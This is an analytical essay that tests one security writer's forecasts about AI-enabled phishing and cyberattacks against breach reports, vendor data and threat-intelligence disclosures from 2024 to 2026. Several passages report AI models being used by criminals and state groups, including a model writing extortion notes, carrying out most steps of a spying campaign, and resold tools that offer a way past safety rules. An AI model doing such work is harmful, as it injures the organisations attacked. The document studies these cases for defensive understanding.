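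The jump from 4 to 56 per cent in one month probably happened because a few popular phishing kits adopted templates made with AI. The emails impersonated many different companies but shared the same design, and the jump was too sudden to reflect thousands of phishers separately deciding to try a chatbot. November's sample was smaller than the later ones, although its result matched earlier months. Grimes expected AI to reach most phishers through such kits. An "AI-written" email may therefore involve little work, since a kit's developer can generate a template once and every copy that customers send then counts as AI phishing.

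Baker and Cartier write that these mass campaigns were more polished versions of familiar lures, not individually researched spear phishing. Automatic personalisation was fairly common and often went wrong. Some emails arrived with a raw placeholder instead of the victim's company domain name, and such failures did not decline during 2025.

Hoxhunt's figures for most of 2025 are about a twentieth of KnowBe4's. Baker and Cartier suggest that AI-written phishing had been reaching filters in large numbers for some time before much of it got through. If filtering explained the whole gap, reducing the share of phishing that used AI from 84 per cent to 4 per cent, a message without AI would have been about 126 times as likely to get through as one with it. KnowBe4 argues that AI instead helps phishing evade filters. The two companies' definitions of AI use probably account for much more of the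 difference than filtering does.

By Hoxhunt's count, AI use in phishing email was far higher at the end of 2025 than a month earlier, but still well below 100 per cent.

The telecommunications company Verizon tracks AI text in malicious email in its annual study of security incidents, the *Data Breach Investigations Report*. According to CIO Dive, the 2025 edition found that such text had doubled in the past year, while DomainTools (2025) gives the period as two years. Decarne, writing for Mimecast, says the 2026 edition again describes a doubling compared with earlier years. A doubling shows that AI text is becoming more common but not how common it is, since a rise from 5 to 10 per cent and one from 40 to 80 per cent are both doublings.

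### How one company's number spreads

Several apparently separate sources give a figure just above 80 per cent, which makes it look better established than it is. *SoK* (2025), a scholarly survey of LLM-generated phishing, repeats KnowBe4's 82 per cent as fact. The software company Kaseya said that AI-generated phishing had become "the baseline" in 2025 and gave a figure of 83 per cent, which it took from industry research, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026). That figure is probably KnowBe4's 82.6 per cent, rounded up.

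The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also gave a figure of over 80 per cent in 2025. It is close to KnowBe4's in size and date, so the two may have the same origin. Without knowing what ENISA based its figure on, we can't treat it as independent confirmation.

### Whether the language errors have gone

Grimes's older forecast, that misspelled and oddly worded phishing was coming to an end, can be tested without detecting AI. One could count the mistakes in random samples of phishing emails from each year since 2022. The Columbia and Barracuda collection would suit this well because it begins nine months before ChatGPT, but the published analysis compares emails that look AI-written with those that do not, rather than early emails with late ones.

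The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from Hoxhunt's analysts Baker and Cartier, who report that cheap, established phishing kits "containing obvious errors" dominated until the end of 2025, although grammar and graphics improved over the year. Old templates were still in use after the December surge. Grimes seems to have been right about the direction of the change, but it took much longer than his rule of thumb about criminals' adoption of AI would suggest. Three years after ChatGPT made fluent English free, many phishers were still sending emails with obvious errors, perhaps because the old kits still made money.

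Grimes mentioned in November 2025 that KnowBe4 had decided to stop teaching such mistakes as the primary sign of phishing. The decision is sensible even if many phishing emails still contain them. A badly written request for a password remains suspicious, but an employee who relies on spotting mistakes will trust a well-written one.

Proofpoint, another email security company, makes the stronger claim that AI gives attackers fluent text in any language "with no typos or translation artifacts", in The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (October 2026). The article supports this with examples rather than a count. In one, a single attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company, using a different account and asking about a different property each time, and ended every conversation by asking the agent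 to join a video meeting. One agent received an enquiry at 2:58 in the morning and the meeting invitation 13 minutes later. The article treats the campaign as typical of what AI can now write in seconds, but gives no evidence that AI wrote it, and a patient person could write 30 short property enquiries in an afternoon.

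## What breach, loss and threat reports show

Grimes has long maintained that social engineering plays a part in 70 to 90 per cent of successful cyberattacks. If he is right, AI that makes deception easier could affect most hacking. He went further in February 2026, writing in *Google Reports On Adversarial Use of AI in Late 2025* that spear-phishing emails are involved in "the vast majority of successful attacks" (Grimes, 2026). Two large annual studies of breaches give much lower figures, partly because they count something different.

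### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 and draws on data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, law enforcement and insurers. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 per cent of breaches and by abusing login credentials in 13 per cent. Verizon classes 16 per cent of all breaches as social engineering.

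Mandiant, a Google company that investigates intrusions for the victims, gives a fuller breakdown in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The shares below include only cases in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers first got in.

| Initial access, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Software flaw | 32% |
| Voice phishing | 11% |
| Foothold left by another group of attackers | 10% |
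| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Malicious or compromised websites and advertisements | 8% |
| Email phishing | 6% |
| Insiders | 6% |
| Another organisation's compromised systems | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Email and voice phishing add up to 17 per cent. But Mandiant counts initial access, meaning how an attacker first gets into the victim's systems, while Grimes counts any attack in which deception played a part. If an employee types a password into a fake login page, and the thief sells it to someone who logs in months later, Mandiant would typically record stolen credentials, because the login is the first malicious activity it can find. Grimes could fairly call the same case social engineering. Deception may also have played a part in the footholds left by other groups and in the malicious advertisements. Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers, who commonly get their jobs under false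 identities.

But even a very generous count falls short of his range. If deception played a part in every intrusion that did not begin with a software flaw, the share would be 68 per cent by Mandiant's figures and 69 per cent by Verizon's. To reach 90 per cent, about two-thirds of the intrusions through software flaws would also have to involve deception. Verizon found what it calls a human element in 62 per cent of breaches, a category broader than social engineering because it includes people's mistakes.

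Social engineering therefore probably matters in many more breaches than the 16 or 17 per cent, but in fewer than Grimes says. His range could still be right for a wider set of crimes. A company that pays a fake invoice may call its bank and the police without hiring Mandiant, since nobody broke into its systems. His statement about spear-phishing emails is much harder to defend, because all email phishing made up 6 per cent of Mandiant's cases.

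### From email to the telephone

The share of Mandiant's cases that began with email phishing fell from 22 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023, 14 per cent in 2024 and 6 per cent in 2025, during the same years that chatbots made phishing emails easier to write. This share can fall even if the number of attacks rises, and Mandiant refined its social engineering categories for the latest edition of its report. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, email phishing still began 12 per cent of intrusions in 2025.

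Software flaws account for a growing share of breaches. Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) reports that nearly 38 per cent of breaches in Verizon's 2024 edition used compromised credentials, more than double the share for phishing or for software flaws. The share for flaws then rose from 20 per cent in the 2025 edition to 31 per cent in the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. AI can help attackers find and use flaws, but CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to slow patching than to AI. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the most critical flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent, and the median time to do so grew from 32 days to 43.

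Voice phishing grew in 2025 to become the second most common way attackers broke into systems, according to Mandiant. One group phoned employees and persuaded them to hand over credentials and approve a malicious copy of a business application. The victims later received extortion demands. Another group called company help desks, posed as employees and asked for password resets. SecurityWeek reports from Mandiant's data that voice phishing was the most common method in attacks on cloud systems, at 23 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for email phishing and 6 per cent for software flaws.

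This partly supports Grimes's January 2024 argument that the conversation with the victim matters more than the first email. But Mandiant defines voice phishing as involving a live person who steers the conversation, so people still did the talking in the form of social engineering that grew most, although AI may have helped them prepare or disguise their voices.

### Losses

Grimes also hoped in January 2024 that defenders' AI would keep overall damage from growing much. Losses reported to the FBI rose by a third that year, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion, according to the bureau's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024. Reported losses from business email compromise fell slightly, to about $2.8 billion.

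Phishing complaints fell from about 299,000 to 193,000, while recorded phishing losses rose from $19 million to $70 million. Both sums are tiny fractions of total losses, probably because a phishing message is usually the first step in a crime that the FBI records under another category. Investment fraud losses increased the most, by about $2 billion, which was roughly half of the overall rise. These frauds often depend on weeks of friendly messages, which a chatbot could write, but the totals do not show how often chatbots wrote them.

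Ransomware losses are more encouraging. Verizon found ransomware in 48 per cent of breaches, up from 44 per cent, but 69 per cent of victims did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Overall damage still grew considerably in 2024, contrary to Grimes's hope. This does not show that defenders' AI failed, since losses might have been higher without it.

Grimes relies on Chainalysis, the cryptocurrency-tracing company, for the gains that AI brings to criminals. In his February post he wrote that "AI-enabled cybercrimes" stole 4.5 times more value. A month later he described the figure more narrowly, as being about scams. Chainalysis appears to have compared the average takings of scam operations that had paid sellers of AI tools in cryptocurrency with those of operations that had not. If so, the figure concerns cryptocurrency scams and does not cover ransomware or stolen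 data. It would also classify scammers by what they bought, so the AI group would leave out a gang that writes all its messages with a free chatbot and include one that bought a tool but never used it.

### How much of the hacking is AI's work

The breach studies cannot directly test the forecast that AI would drive most hacking by the end of 2026, because they classify breaches by how attackers got in, not by the software they used. A victim who receives a fluent email or a call from a supposed colleague rarely learns whether the attacker used AI.

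Mandiant says attackers were using AI more, especially early in their operations, but it does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches "were the direct result of AI". It says most successful intrusions still stemmed from human and systemic failures. Grimes had told readers in July 2025 that a successful attack on them that year would probably involve AI. Both could be right, since an attacker can use a chatbot to polish an email and then succeed because the victim had no second check on payments.

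Companies that run AI models can see what criminals ask for, but mostly only on their own models. Google's Threat Intelligence Group has published a series of reports on what Google sees, and it also tracks attackers who use other companies' AI. Grimes considers these reports among the best available and calls them "a very good proxy" for the state of AI-enabled cybercrime, so they are a reasonable check on his forecasts.

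Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) appeared on 5 November 2025, the same day as Grimes's forecast about most hacking. It reported the first malware Google had seen query a language model during a live operation. A Russian government-backed group had used the malware against Ukraine, with the model generating commands to gather documents and system information. Google listed five malware families with new AI features. It had seen three in real operations, and the other two were experimental. One of the experimental families was PromptLock, the ransomware from ESET's August report that Grimes had cited, which Google identified as a proof of concept.

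The February 2026 issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that government-backed groups were using AI to research people and write to them in the right language and tone. An Iranian group gave Google's Gemini model a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to engage that person. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries at defence companies. Google also described "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation before the attacker sends anything harmful. This is close to what Grimes had predicted two years earlier. However, these cases involve well-resourced spies and selected targets, and do not establish that ordinary phishers do the same in bulk.

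Google had not seen these groups achieve anything that fundamentally changed the threat. It had also found no evidence that attackers were using agentic AI to automate spear phishing or run whole campaigns, though criminals were increasingly interested in it.

Grimes reported both points fairly. He called the absence of fundamental change possibly the only good note in Google's findings, since attackers were using AI for traditional attacks, but more pervasively and with fewer mistakes. He also noted that Google was not yet talking about autonomous agents and "fully automated hackbots", which he had predicted in his book *How AI and Quantum Impact Cyber Threats and Defenses* would become the norm in 2026. Google's findings covered the last quarter of 2025, so they are not evidence against that prediction. But Grimes also hedged it by adding that if such bots did not explode in 2026, they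 would arrive "sooner rather than later", which sets no date by which he could be proved wrong.

### Autonomous attacks arrive

Google's findings soon changed. The May issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first case in which Google believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims, and Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" this. KnowBe4's *Adversarial Use of AI is Evolving* (2026) dropped the "may" and said Google had blocked the attack before it succeeded.

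In the same issue, Google reported that a group it suspected of links to China had used agentic tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The tools looked for weaknesses and chose some of their next steps with little human oversight. Attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that by September a criminal group had used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. On 16 November 2026, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for security updates to widely used software,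 worked out which flaws they fixed, and attacked computers whose owners had not yet installed them, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion.

Grimes had predicted this kind of attack, and it came within the year he named. But it was not social engineering, because the system did not deceive anyone, and there is little sign that it was typical. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, although investigators found stolen data on the attackers' server. Some AI-generated exploits did not work. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, said that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

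Google announced the first fully automated attack it had found six weeks before the end of the year, which would be unlikely if autonomous attacks made up most hacking. It may have missed earlier ones, since it learned of this one from a server that the attackers had left exposed. Whether the attack was the first also depends on how much human involvement one allows. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Since AI carried out most of the steps, that was also an autonomous attack in the sense used here. But with only a handful of such cases over a year, autonomous attacks are still far from the norm.

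Companies that sell security products also have a commercial reason to present the threat dramatically. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's own AI defence product alongside the warning. The measurements are less dramatic but still worrying. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days exploited by attackers in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well have contributed, though the count alone does not show how much. If it did, a good deal of the growth in AI-driven hacking in 2026 came from exploiting software flaws, which training employees to recognise phishing does little to stop.

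### Whether attackers need less skill

In the best-known case, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much to ask for, and it wrote the extortion notes. Anthropic judged that this work would otherwise have needed a team. The case shows that AI can replace accomplices, but it does not show that the criminal was a beginner.

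Another case in the same Anthropic report is closer to Grimes's claim. Someone who offered ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 appeared unable to build working malware without Claude's help. Google found a similar case, malware that uses Gemini to write part of its code. Google suspected that one person or a small group with modest technical ability had made it, and that it was still at the testing stage.

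The security company Talos (2026) investigated an attack early in the year and noted that anyone could make a similar phishing page with a few AI prompts and no code.

Google studied advertisements on English- and Russian-language criminal forums in 2025 and found that almost every notable AI tool for sale promised support for phishing. It concluded that such tools lower the barrier for less sophisticated criminals. However, the advertisements are a poor guide to what buyers get. Xanthorox, a toolkit, was advertised as a custom-built, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing, but Google discovered that it ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini. A buyer of such a tool gets convenience and perhaps a way past the safety rules, but not a more capable model.

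Records of what criminals asked AI for are more informative. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches their activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Verizon used some of this work in its report. The median attacker sought AI's help with 15 techniques, and some sought help with 40 or 50. Most of the malware and tools that attackers developed with AI used well-known techniques, for which Verizon found a median of 55 existing malware examples. Less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known example.

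AI thus mostly gave these attackers abilities that other criminals already had. This is roughly what we would expect if AI helps less skilled attackers catch up, although skilled attackers might make the same requests to save time. Anthropic concluded that orchestration, the ability to organise AI into a working operation, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers, and that technical skill no longer does. If so, Grimes is right that technical knowledge has become less of a barrier, but attackers still differ in how much they can do with the same model. The sample leaves out anyone who used another company's model, ran one on their own computer or avoided detection, and the most capable attackers are probably the most likely to have done so.
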